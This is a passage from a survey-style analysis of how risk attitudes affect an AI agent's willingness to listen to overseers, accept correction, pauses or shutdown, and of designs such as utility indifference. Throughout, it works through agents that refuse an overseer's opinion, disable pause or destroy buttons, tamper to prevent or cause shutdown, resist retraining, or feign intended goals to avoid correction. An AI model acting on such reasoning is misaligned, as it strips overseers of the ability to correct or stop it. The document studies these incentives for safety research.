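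The theorem doesn't imply that the agent always ends up better off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to them, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so they go. If it then turns out to be windy, the true information has misled them, because they get 6 instead of 8. But the expected value of finding out whether it is raining before they decide is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8 ≈ 9.3, which is more than the 8 they get by staying in.

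The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function, so it covers agents whose risk aversion comes from a concave u. Concavity changes only how much the information is worth. In the running example, suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability 10%, whether the plan is good or bad. Hearing her answer raises the risk-neutral agent's value from 70 to 79, so it would give up as much as 9 to hear it. Without her answer, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would switch itself off, and hearing it raises the agent's value from 0 to 59.4. With α = 0.03, her answer is worth nothing, because the agent values the plan at about −53 even after she approves it, and switches itself off.

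Good's result also requires that the information be free and that receiving it not change the agent's options or utility function. Neth points out that asking Alice about the hotel might change what she wants. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that advanced AI agents could be certain of this, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

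An agent that takes messages literally can also do worse by listening. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A bet pays 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, so on average it loses 1/3. After either message, an agent that considers only the words thinks teal has a probability of one half and takes the bet, so it would have done better not to ask. An agent that also considered why the owner chose those words would realise that "teal or ochre" means the handkerchief is ochre. An agent that interprets an overseer's remarks too literally could have the same reason to avoid them.

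### Refusing free information

Good's theorem relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers lottery B to lottery A must also prefer a 30% chance of B to a 30% chance of A when the remaining 70% leads to lottery C either way. Risk-weighted expected utility and CVaR can violate independence, even though both satisfy dominance.

In *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, Wakker (1988) proved that any agent that violates independence will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose an agent prefers B to A but prefers the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C. Before it chooses between the mixtures, someone offers to tell it whether C will occur. If it learns that C won't occur, it will choose B. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing the mixture of B and C, which it likes less, so it declines. Wakker assumes that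 the agent can foresee its later choice but can't bind itself to a different one. He presents the result as an argument for independence.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give an example based on a puzzle of Allais's. An agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and chooses between two sets of prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
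| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent maximises risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² and values each dollar equally. The safe option is worth 1,000. The risky option pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $2,000 with probability 0.10, so it is worth

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 980.1 + 10 = 990.1.

The agent chooses the safe option. Suppose it can first find out whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × $2,000 ≈ $1,653, and the agent switches to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing the risky option at the start, which is worth $990.10 to the agent. The agent refuses the information and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

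The information would mislead the agent only if it held ticket 1, in which case it would switch and get nothing. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such refusals of information by the risk of misleading evidence, which can outweigh the benefits of accurate evidence for a risk-averse agent. Good's theorem shows that the benefits always outweigh this risk for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

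The same can happen with an overseer's opinion. Suppose she is wrong 30% of the time and the risk-weighted agent, again with r(p) = p², is considering the plan in the running example. Without her opinion, it values the plan at 43 and acts. If she approves, the value rises to about 73 and it still acts. If she objects, the chance that the plan is good falls to 79%, the value falls to −200 + 0.794² × 300 ≈ −11, and the agent switches itself off.

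If the agent listens, it will therefore do as she says, so listening is worth the same to it as deferring, 27.9. This is 15.1 less than acting without her opinion, so the agent would give up as much as 15.1 to avoid hearing her opinion, even though it is free to ignore it. Listening lowers the chance of the loss from 10% to 3%, but it also lowers the chance of the prize from 90% to 63%, and the agent gives more weight to the second change.

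The table gives the value of listening when the agent is free to decide afterwards. This value differs from that of deferring only where the agent would ignore her answer:

| Rule | Setting | Without listening | Listening, error rate 10% | Listening, error rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 (acts) | 79 | 70 |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | 0 (off) | 59.4 | 23.1 |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | 0 (off) | 56.4 | 14.5 |
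| CVaR | worst 10% | 0 (off) | −20 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 (acts) | 61.6 | 27.9 |

The CVaR agent refuses to listen when the overseer is wrong 10% of the time. If it listened, it would act on her approval, which would leave a 1% chance of losing 200, and in advance it considers that chance too high. When she is wrong 30% of the time, it switches itself off whatever she says, so listening makes no difference. Refusing to listen affects safety differently for the two agents, because the CVaR agent then switches itself off, whereas the risk-weighted agent carries out its plan.

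### Does this undermine deference?

Neth uses such cases in the first of his two arguments against the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the value of deference to the value of information, but agents that follow rules such as risk-weighted expected utility don't always value information. Neth concludes that such an agent may have no incentive to learn what Alice wants, and so may not defer to her.

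This argument doesn't work if the human is infallible, because deferring then never leaves the agent worse off than acting or switching off would have. The same is true in the lottery if the agent can learn whether it holds ticket 1. It would take the safe option with that ticket and the risky option with any other, so it would never get less than $1,000. That strategy is worth 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 1,010, and the agent would accept the information. A rule that violates independence can therefore explain a refusal to defer only if the overseer's answer is fallible or incomplete.

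Real overseers are fallible, so the argument does apply to them. In the running example, the risk-weighted agent's attitude depends on the error rate:

- Below about 20%, it wants to hear the overseer and will do as she says.
- Between about 20% and 33%, it refuses to hear her, because it knows it would obey an objection.
- Above about 33%, it doesn't mind hearing her, because it would go ahead even if she objected.

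Neth's distinction between learning the human's view and being bound by it matters most in the last case. In his hotel example with a 2% error rate, listening to Alice is worth exactly 40 to Rob, because he will book no matter what she says, while deferring to her is worth slightly less. An agent that values information may therefore still resist an overseer who can stop it, and Neth calls its incentive to listen "cold comfort".

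The agent could also avoid the problem by committing in advance to a course of action and keeping to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that a resolute agent never needs to refuse free information, though they consider this a somewhat trivial result. Resolute choice does not help the overseer here, because at a 30% error rate the risk-weighted agent would commit to carrying out the plan whatever she said.

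Being bound to obey the human can also help the agent. An agent that distrusts its own ability to update its beliefs thinks it might misinterpret a correct answer. Deferring to an infallible human avoids this danger because the agent only has to do as she says. Neth's doubts about updating therefore give such an agent a reason to defer rather than merely listen.

### Ambiguity about the plan or the overseer

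Some agents dislike not knowing the probabilities of outcomes. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Pettigrew illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on "yellow or black", which has a known probability of two thirds, than on "yellow or red", whose probability could be anywhere from one third to one.

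One rule that fits this preference is Γ-maximin, which ranks each option by its lowest expected value over all the probabilities consistent with the evidence. For a prize of 1, "yellow or black" is worth 2/3 and "yellow or red" is worth 1/3. Suppose the agent can learn whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3, so the agent would switch to "yellow or red". In advance, it values that bet at only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "yellow or black", so it refuses to find out whether the ball is yellow.

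Ambiguity aversion can make an agent more or less willing to defer. If an agent using Γ-maximin knows that its overseer errs 10% of the time, but thinks the plan's chance of success could be anything from 50% to 90%, then in the worst case acting is worth −50 and deferring is worth 35, so it defers. If it is instead sure that the plan has a 90% chance of success, but thinks the overseer's error rate could be anything from 0 to 30%, then acting is worth 70 and deferring could be worth as little as 57, so it acts. An agent that assumed an error rate of 15%, the middle of that range, would value deferring at 73.5 and defer.

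In this example, the agent has more reason to ask the overseer if it doubts the plan, but more reason to ignore her if it doubts her reliability. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) also treats uncertainty as a property of an agent together with whoever or whatever supports it. Most other work considers only how confident the agent is in its own action.

### Agents that hand decisions to a mentor

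*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent whose caution makes it ask for help. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of its world. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their total probability exceeds β, a number that sets how pessimistic it is. It then finds the policy whose expected reward in the worst of those models is highest. Y is that worst-case expected reward.

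Before each step, the agent decides whether to let a mentor choose the action. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out the reward X that the mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if Y = 0 or if X > Y + Z, where Z is positive random noise.

We can apply this to a single decision in the running example by rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, as the model requires. The loss becomes 0, shutdown 2/3 and the prize 1. An agent with β = 0.85 ignores the model in which the plan fails, so it acts without asking. An agent with β = 0.95 considers both models. The worst case is 0 for the plan and 2/3 for shutdown, so Y = 2/3.

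Suppose this agent is sure that the mentor would carry out the plan. It draws X = 1 with probability 0.9 and X = 0 otherwise. If Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.9 × 1/6 = 15%, and otherwise switches itself off. If it had no safe alternative to the plan, Y would be 0 and it would always defer.

Cohen and Hutter prove three results about this agent:

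- In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's.
- The probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.
- If an event has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might.

For an event E, the probability in the last result is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for a "doom" model of E. This model matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, so the agent can't rule it out by observation before E happens. If β is high enough, the doom model stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E then has a worst-case value of zero. The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action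 would lower the required β.

Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same high probability, the agent's own pessimistic estimate is that an unprecedented event can't help it gain reward. Disabling the off switch would be such an event if it had never happened before and a program of limited complexity could detect it from the agent's history. However, the guarantee covers only the first occurrence, so it would no longer apply if the mentor had once disabled the switch for maintenance.

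These guarantees depend on demanding conditions. The true world and the mentor's policy must be among the models the agent considers, and the rewards it actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. Running the agent is also intractable except with very simple classes of models.

The agent is willing to ask the mentor because it judges its own policy by the worst case but judges the mentor by a randomly drawn case. If it used the worst case for both, a mentor who didn't randomise could never look better than the agent, because Y is already the best worst case that any policy can achieve. The agent would then ask only when Y was 0. It avoids acting on its own because it is pessimistic, but it turns to the mentor because its designers chose a rule that makes it do so.

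The mentor also differs from an overseer with a switch in that she chooses an action when asked instead of judging the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only monitors an agent may not recognise that a complex sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never carry it out herself.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

More recent work gives stronger guarantees about reward by making different assumptions. An agent that knows nothing about its world can't tell which of two untried actions leads to permanent high reward and which to permanent low reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) solves this "Heaven or Hell" problem by giving the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what she would do. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help when its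 situation is too different from any it has seen before.

They prove that, even if some mistakes are irreversible, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero over time, as does the proportion of steps on which the agent asks for help. The main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only avoiding catastrophe, not pursuing reward.

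The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10.

An agent can be cautious in unfamiliar situations without asking anyone for help. The agent in Plaut (2025), *Learning When Not to Learn*, has no mentor. It can abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0, or act for a reward that is at most 1 but could be arbitrarily bad, and it abstains when an input is too unfamiliar. Plaut shows that this can work well when inputs keep coming from the same distribution, but if every input is far from anything in its training, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial, which a mentor could tell it.

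Asking also takes the overseer's time, which Good's theorem doesn't include. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention and can either search for missing information or ask for it. Once an agent has finished the work that doesn't need the information, its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. An agent with more of that work left may do better to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. But its question may delay another agent's more important one. If every agent asked whenever it was slightly unsure, the overseer might not reach the most dangerous plans in time.

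If an agent chooses for itself whether to consult its overseer, concave utility is the form of caution that best supports asking. Under Good's assumptions, an agent with concave utility never has a reason to refuse the overseer's opinion, and its risk aversion can make that opinion much more valuable. Agents that follow risk-weighted expected utility, CVaR or ambiguity aversion may refuse to hear an overseer they consider fallible. Designers can instead build in a rule for asking, as Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, do, but their guarantees assume that the agent follows the rule, whether or not it would choose to ask.

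## Pauses, changes of goal and the timing of intervention

Overseers often want to repair an agent and keep using it. They may retrain it, give it a new goal, or pause it while they decide what to do. An agent that would accept being switched off might not accept a new goal, because the changed agent would keep acting, and the present agent judges the results by its present goal. If Russell's coffee robot were retrained to cut its owner's caffeine, it might pour away coffee the owner had made, which is worse by the original robot's standards than being off.

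### Correction as a gamble

Suppose the agent in the running example expects a correction to be worth +60 or −60 by its present goal, at even odds. With CARA utility and α = 0.01, the certainty equivalent is

−100 × ln((e^(−0.6) + e^(0.6))/2) = −100 × ln(1.185) ≈ −17.

The agent therefore ranks shutdown (0) above continuing (−6.8), and continuing above correction (−17). It would let the overseer switch it off but has a reason to stop her from retraining it. If it can switch itself off, it will do so to avoid retraining.

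This gamble has the same form as the one over what happens to the world after shutdown. Overseers can try to make the shutdown gamble safer by keeping the world stable while the agent is off. They can do less to stabilize the outcome of a correction, since its purpose is to change what the agent does.

| Rule | Setting | Continuing | Shutdown | Correction, ±60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | 0 | 0 |
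| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | 0 | −17 |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | 0 | −36 |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | 0 | −60 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | 0 | −30 |

Three of these agents prefer shutdown to continuing, but only the CVaR agent also prefers correction to continuing. Telling an agent what the correction will involve could make it more willing to accept correction. If the CARA agent learned that the result would be at most 20 better or worse than shutdown, it would value correction at −2 and prefer it to continuing. It would still prefer shutdown to correction, as any risk-averse agent would while the correction's average is 0.

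Knowing that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't alone make an agent more willing to accept correction. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent has an incentive to make the programmers believe it already has the goal they intended, and it might act on that goal until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Penalising deception would give it a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

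### When the agent doubts its own goal

The ranking can change if the agent treats its present goal as an estimate of what it should be pursuing. Suppose the payoffs measure success at what it should be pursuing, and correction yields 60 if it improves the agent's goal and −60 if it makes the goal worse. The CARA agent then prefers correction to continuing if it thinks the chance of improvement is above 59%, and prefers correction to shutdown if it thinks the chance is above 65%. At 90%, correction is worth about 39 to the agent, so it moves from last place to first.

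A risk-neutral agent would still refuse, since even a guaranteed 60 is less than the plan's average of 70. But an overseer's wish to correct the agent may be evidence that the plan is bad. Suppose she asks for a correction when she thinks the plan is bad, and she misjudges 10% of plans. Her request then lowers the plan's chance of being good to 50% and its average to −50. A correction with a 90% chance of improving the goal is worth 48 on average, so the risk-neutral agent now accepts it too.

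One objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that this willingness may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group. In the post's example, an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is sure about the paperclips but unsure which colour people like best.

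In the argument, the agent defers because the overseer knows something about the right goal that it doesn't. But if her behaviour reveals what she knows, the agent can also learn it by studying her. If the CARA agent could learn this way whether its plan is good, and carried it out only if so, that would be worth 84.1 to the agent. This is as much as it gets from deferring to a human who never errs, and more than the 39 it expects from correction. Once the agent has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown and correction now, so that it can finish learning and then act for itself.

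Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the agent believe that human behaviour is uninformative, because the agent would then have no reason to defer. Some uncertainty may remain that no evidence can resolve. A risk-averse agent might respond to this uncertainty by switching itself off, but that would be its own choice, whatever the overseer wanted.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether to maximise satisfaction, which is the mistake they want to fix.

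One reply is that the objection depends on such a mistake. If the agent starts out giving some probability to the right goal and interprets the evidence correctly, it will end up knowing what people want, and any correction it then refuses would have been an error. This reasoning is valid, but overseers want the power to correct an agent mainly in case its starting assumptions are wrong. A better defence of uncertainty is that learning takes time, and the agent has a reason to listen to the overseer until it has learned what she knows. That protection is weakest for the most capable agents because they would learn fastest.

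### Pause and destroy buttons

A pause can be reversed, so an agent that expects to resume its work loses only time. If it discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per step, a ten-step pause reduces the value of a guaranteed payoff of 100 to about 35. If the CARA agent in the running example applies its utility function to payoffs discounted in this way, the same pause shrinks the prize to 35 and the loss to 70. The agent values this smaller gamble at 17.9, so it prefers the pause to either running now or being off. However, if the agent expects the overseer to use the pause to retrain it, it will like the pause no better than the retraining.

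Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot with a pause button and a destroy button in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and revised the analysis in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The robot's objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and it doesn't try to learn what they want.

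For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability that she would attain it if she tried. It raises each probability to a power ζ greater than 1 and adds up the results to get X, her effective number of attainable goals. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes between them, gives X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The robot therefore prefers people to have reliable options. Heitzig and Potham compare this to a theory of choice that transforms probabilities. The risk-weighted agent in the running example also squares probabilities.

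In the 2025 version, the robot's reward at each step is

−(Σ X^(−ξ))^η,

where the sum runs over everyone affected. The parameter ξ controls aversion to inequality between people. With ξ = 1, reducing one person's options from two to one can't be made up for by any gain to someone else who already has at least two. The parameter η does the same for inequality over time. The 2026 version adds a parameter ρ for aversion to uncertainty, which enters the formula in the same way as α enters CARA utility. The robot thus has constant absolute risk aversion about long-term human power, measured in bits.

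In the button model, one person has a button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. The robot chooses whether to disable both buttons, leave only the pause button working, or leave both working. The person has y options while the robot is active and only x while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button gives her one more option, except after the robot has been destroyed. At every step, the robot expects her to choose a pause with probability p and destruction with probability q, if the buttons allow it. She can end a pause at the next step, but destruction is permanent.

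For ξη = 1, the equations in the 2026 paper imply that the robot prefers a working pause button to none if

γ × p × (y − x) < (x + 1)/y,

where γ is the robot's discount factor. The left side is roughly the number of options the person loses to pauses. If the robot simply maximised her average number of options, the right side would be 1, because the button itself gives her one extra option. When the robot is useful, (x + 1)/y is usually below 1, so its aversion to low human power makes it less tolerant of pauses. With y = 100, x = 50 and γ = 0.99, a robot without this aversion leaves the button working if p is below 2.0%. The limit falls to 1.0% for ξη = 1 and to 0.7% for ξη = 2. This is because the more averse the robot is, the more weight it gives to the times when it is paused and the person has fewest options.

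The robot is much less willing to leave the destroy button working. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot leaves only the pause button working if p is below about 1/11 and q is not negligible. For p = 1% and ξη = 1, their equations give a limit on q of about 0.08% per step. If destruction is more likely than that, the permanent loss of the robot's help outweighs the benefit of the extra option.

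The 2025 paper gives thresholds for x, with y = 100 and p = 1%. If q is 0.1%, the robot leaves both buttons working only if x is at least about 92, which means its help adds no more than about eight options. If q is 1%, the robot disables the destroy button even when its help adds nothing, because destroying the robot would also remove the options that the buttons provide. The paper also reports that at q = 1% the robot disables both buttons only if x is below about 1, but this figure appears to be wrong, since the 2026 equations give about 49. By the 2026 equations, a robot that roughly doubled a person's options would disable a pause button that she would use 1% of the time.

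Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They argue that this isn't clearly undesirable, since the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power by their measure. But the robot treats button presses as random events with fixed probabilities, so it doesn't account for the possibility that someone might pause it because it is doing harm. It also becomes harder to pause as people come to depend on it, because y − x grows. To discourage the robot from creating such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it assume that it will break down at some small rate. This assumption might also make it more willing to be paused. These results come from calculations. The robot in their 2025 experiment, which learned to unlock a door for a person in a small grid world, had no buttons.

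### Scheduled and random stops

An agent may also care about when a stop comes and whether it knows the date. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and discounts by γ, its total reward from running for n steps is

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, a certain stop after 10 steps is worth 6.5. An even chance of stopping at once or after 20 steps is worth (0 + 8.8)/2 = 4.4, although the average stopping time is also 10 steps. The agent would value this gamble the same as a certain stop after about five and a half steps.

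This agent is risk-neutral about its total reward, but it dislikes an uncertain date because each further step adds less to the total than the one before, which makes the total concave in the date. The formula for the total is CARA utility applied to the number of steps, multiplied by a constant, with α = −ln γ ≈ 0.105 for γ = 0.9. The effect is small for a patient agent. With γ = 0.99, a certain date is worth 9.6 and an uncertain one 9.1. An agent that gets −1 per step prefers the uncertain date, which is worth −4.4 to it at γ = 0.9, compared with −6.5 for the certain one.

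Overseers can therefore make a stop more acceptable to the agent by announcing it in advance. Suppose they switch the agent off after each step with probability 10%, so that it runs for ten steps on average. With γ = 0.9, the agent values this arrangement at 5.3, a scheduled stop after ten steps at 6.5, and running forever at 10. Announcing the stop reduces the agent's loss, relative to running forever, from 4.7 to 3.5. The overseers keep all their power to stop the agent, but about three quarters of its motive to resist remains.

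A known date also lets the agent plan. If the stop is scheduled after ten steps, the agent is certain to finish a ten-step task, whereas under the random rule it has only a 39% chance of finishing. An eleven-step task is impossible under the schedule but has a 35% chance of being finished under the random rule, so an agent that cared only about that task would prefer the random rule.

Overseers could also announce the conditions for a stop, such as a spending limit, and the agent could then avoid being stopped by staying within the limit. But such a rule works only as well as its conditions match what the overseers care about, and an agent that wants to mislead them would know exactly what to avoid. A known date for retraining has a similar drawback. An agent that expects to lose its goal has a reason to do what it can for that goal beforehand, including things that can't be undone.

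### When poor results end the run

Some agents are stopped because they run out of resources. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues study this case in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), using a "survival bandit". The agent starts with a budget and repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, so it is risk-neutral by design.

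The threat of termination makes this agent cautious, because it can't collect rewards after the run ends, but also reckless, because it can't lose more than its remaining budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the second effect limited liability, by analogy with a company whose owners don't pay its remaining debts.

Limited liability can overturn a risk-averse agent's preference for shutdown. Suppose the CARA agent in the running example has a budget of 50 and one round left. If the plan fails, the agent loses only 50, and the overseer or someone else bears the other 150. The agent's value for the plan rises from −6.8 to

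−100 × ln(0.9 × e^(−1) + 0.1 × e^(0.5)) ≈ 70,

so it carries out the plan. It would do so with any budget below 190. Stopping an agent after a disaster can therefore weaken its reason to avoid the disaster, if it cares only about what it loses before the stop.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove when each effect prevails:

- With a large enough budget, the agent simply chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
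- With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it running, even if that action has a lower average reward. The precise condition is that the gain in survival probability is large enough relative to the reward it gives up.
- With a small budget and few rounds left, it chooses the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the losses could be.

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. It can ask for more detail, which earns a guaranteed reward of 1. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, or an extremely detailed one, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise. The moderate answer has the highest average reward, 7, compared with 4.5 for the detailed one. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the averages become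 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, and it gives the detailed answer. With the same budget and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail. Once its budget is above 20, it eventually settles on the moderate answer.

Raising the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't deter the assistant, because it already expects to lose everything it has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead reward the outcomes of a safer action. This is guaranteed to work only if the safer and riskier actions have no possible outcomes in common. Making the agent plan over a longer period also favours safer actions.

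Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a simple gamble on five language models. The model has $1 and chooses in each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. It must stop if it runs out of money. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, chose gold when told to think as long as they needed, and silver when told to think as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The researchers present the test as qualitative, and the models are now old, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more willing to exploit limited liability.

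The coin game also shows a drawback of announcing a stop date. In a known final round, an agent with $1 gains $4.50 on average from the gold coin and $1 from the silver one, so it gambles. If each round instead had a 10% chance of being the last, the agent would gain $10 on average by always choosing silver and $9 by choosing gold once and silver after that, so it would do better not to gamble.

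## Choosing the shutdown payoff by design

The shutdown payoff can come from a convention about rewards, from training, or from what people do once the agent is off. Designers can also try to choose a payoff that gives the agent no reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. The right value depends on the agent's attitude to risk, and for some attitudes no fixed value works.

In a model by Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary utility, U_N, if they don't press the button, and a separate shutdown utility, U_S, if they do. U_S is higher if the agent shuts down than if it doesn't. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some ordinary utility to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little, and to cause a press if shutdown is worth too much.

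Suppose the overseer in the running example presses the shutdown button with probability 20%. The agent can tamper to lower that probability to zero or raise it to 60%, and either change reduces the plan's payoff by 5. A risk-neutral agent then prevents the press if the shutdown payoff is below 45 and causes it if the payoff is above 75. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, the limits are about −30 and −1.5. At the usual shutdown payoff of 0, the risk-neutral agent therefore tampers to stay on, while the CARA agent tampers to be switched off. As the reduction from tampering approaches zero, the range of shutdown payoffs at which each agent doesn't tamper shrinks to the value that agent puts on its plan, which is 70 for the risk-neutral agent and −6.8 for the CARA agent.

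### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, devised a technique called utility indifference that keeps the shutdown payoff at this point. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_S + f(a) after a press, where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would expect without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Both branches then have the same expected utility, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, f(a) is a fixed amount that the agent's last action can't affect, so the agent still does best by shutting down.

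Until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent plans exactly as if nobody ever will. If the agent maximizes expected utility, the overseer is no longer a source of risk, so risk aversion gives it no reason to want to remove her.

This works only if designers match utilities rather than average payoffs. Suppose they give the agent in the running example a sure 70 on shutdown, which equals its average payoff from continuing. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent, but the CARA agent values continuing at only −6.8. If nobody would otherwise press the button, it would give up as much as 76.8 to get someone to press it. The correct shutdown payoff for this agent is −6.8, so designers would have to penalize it on shutdown rather than compensate it.

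Designers who write the agent's utility function themselves can apply the formula directly. If the agent's caution comes from training, they have to estimate it, and small errors in the estimate matter. The right shutdown payoff is about 40 for α = 0.005 and −86 for α = 0.02. An agent that received −6.8 for shutting down would resist shutdown in the first case and seek it in the second.

### When matching values is not enough

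An expected-utility agent that values two options equally also values any mixture of them equally. Agents that follow other rules may not. The table shows what happens if designers set the shutdown payoff equal to each agent's own value for the plan and the overseer then presses with probability 20%:

| Rule | Setting | Value of the plan, and shutdown payoff | Value with the switch working | Most it would give up to disable the switch |
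|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| CARA, certainty equivalent | α = 0.01 | −6.8 | −6.8 | 0 |
| Mean–variance | λ = 0.01 | −11 | −21.5 | 10.5 |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −200 | −200 | 0 |
| CVaR | worst 20% | −50 | −110 | 60 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | r(p) = p² | 43 | 35.2 | 7.8 |

The mean–variance agent values both branches at −11, but it dislikes not knowing which it will get. Raising the shutdown payoff to 14 would make it willing to leave the switch alone at this press probability. But it would then prefer a guaranteed press, worth 14, to either alternative, so it would have a reason to cause a press. No sure payment removes both the motive to tamper with the switch and the motive to cause a press.

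A random payment can make every agent in the table indifferent to shutdown. Suppose that when the shutdown button is pressed, the agent gets a draw from the same gamble it would have faced by continuing, which pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Its overall distribution of payoffs is then the same whatever the probability of a press, so any agent that cares only about that distribution is indifferent to how likely a press is. The designers need to know much more than they would for a fixed payment, because they have to reproduce the whole distribution instead of a single number.

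The correction must also change as events unfold. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that starts out indifferent acquires a motive to prevent shutdown if it wins the lottery. When the agent acts over many steps, the correction therefore needs a separate term for each possible history so far. These terms are consistent with one another for expected-utility agents, but can conflict for other agents.

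Suppose the agent learns partway through the plan whether the chance of a loss is zero or 20%, with each equally likely, and the overseer then presses the shutdown switch with probability 20%. An agent that judges by its worst 20% of outcomes values continuing at 100 after good news and −200 after bad. If a press gives the agent a payoff equal to the value of continuing, it is indifferent to being shut down at that point. Before the news arrives, however, it values the plan at −170 with the switch and −50 without it. It would therefore give up as much as 120 to disable the switch before the news, but nothing to disable it afterward.

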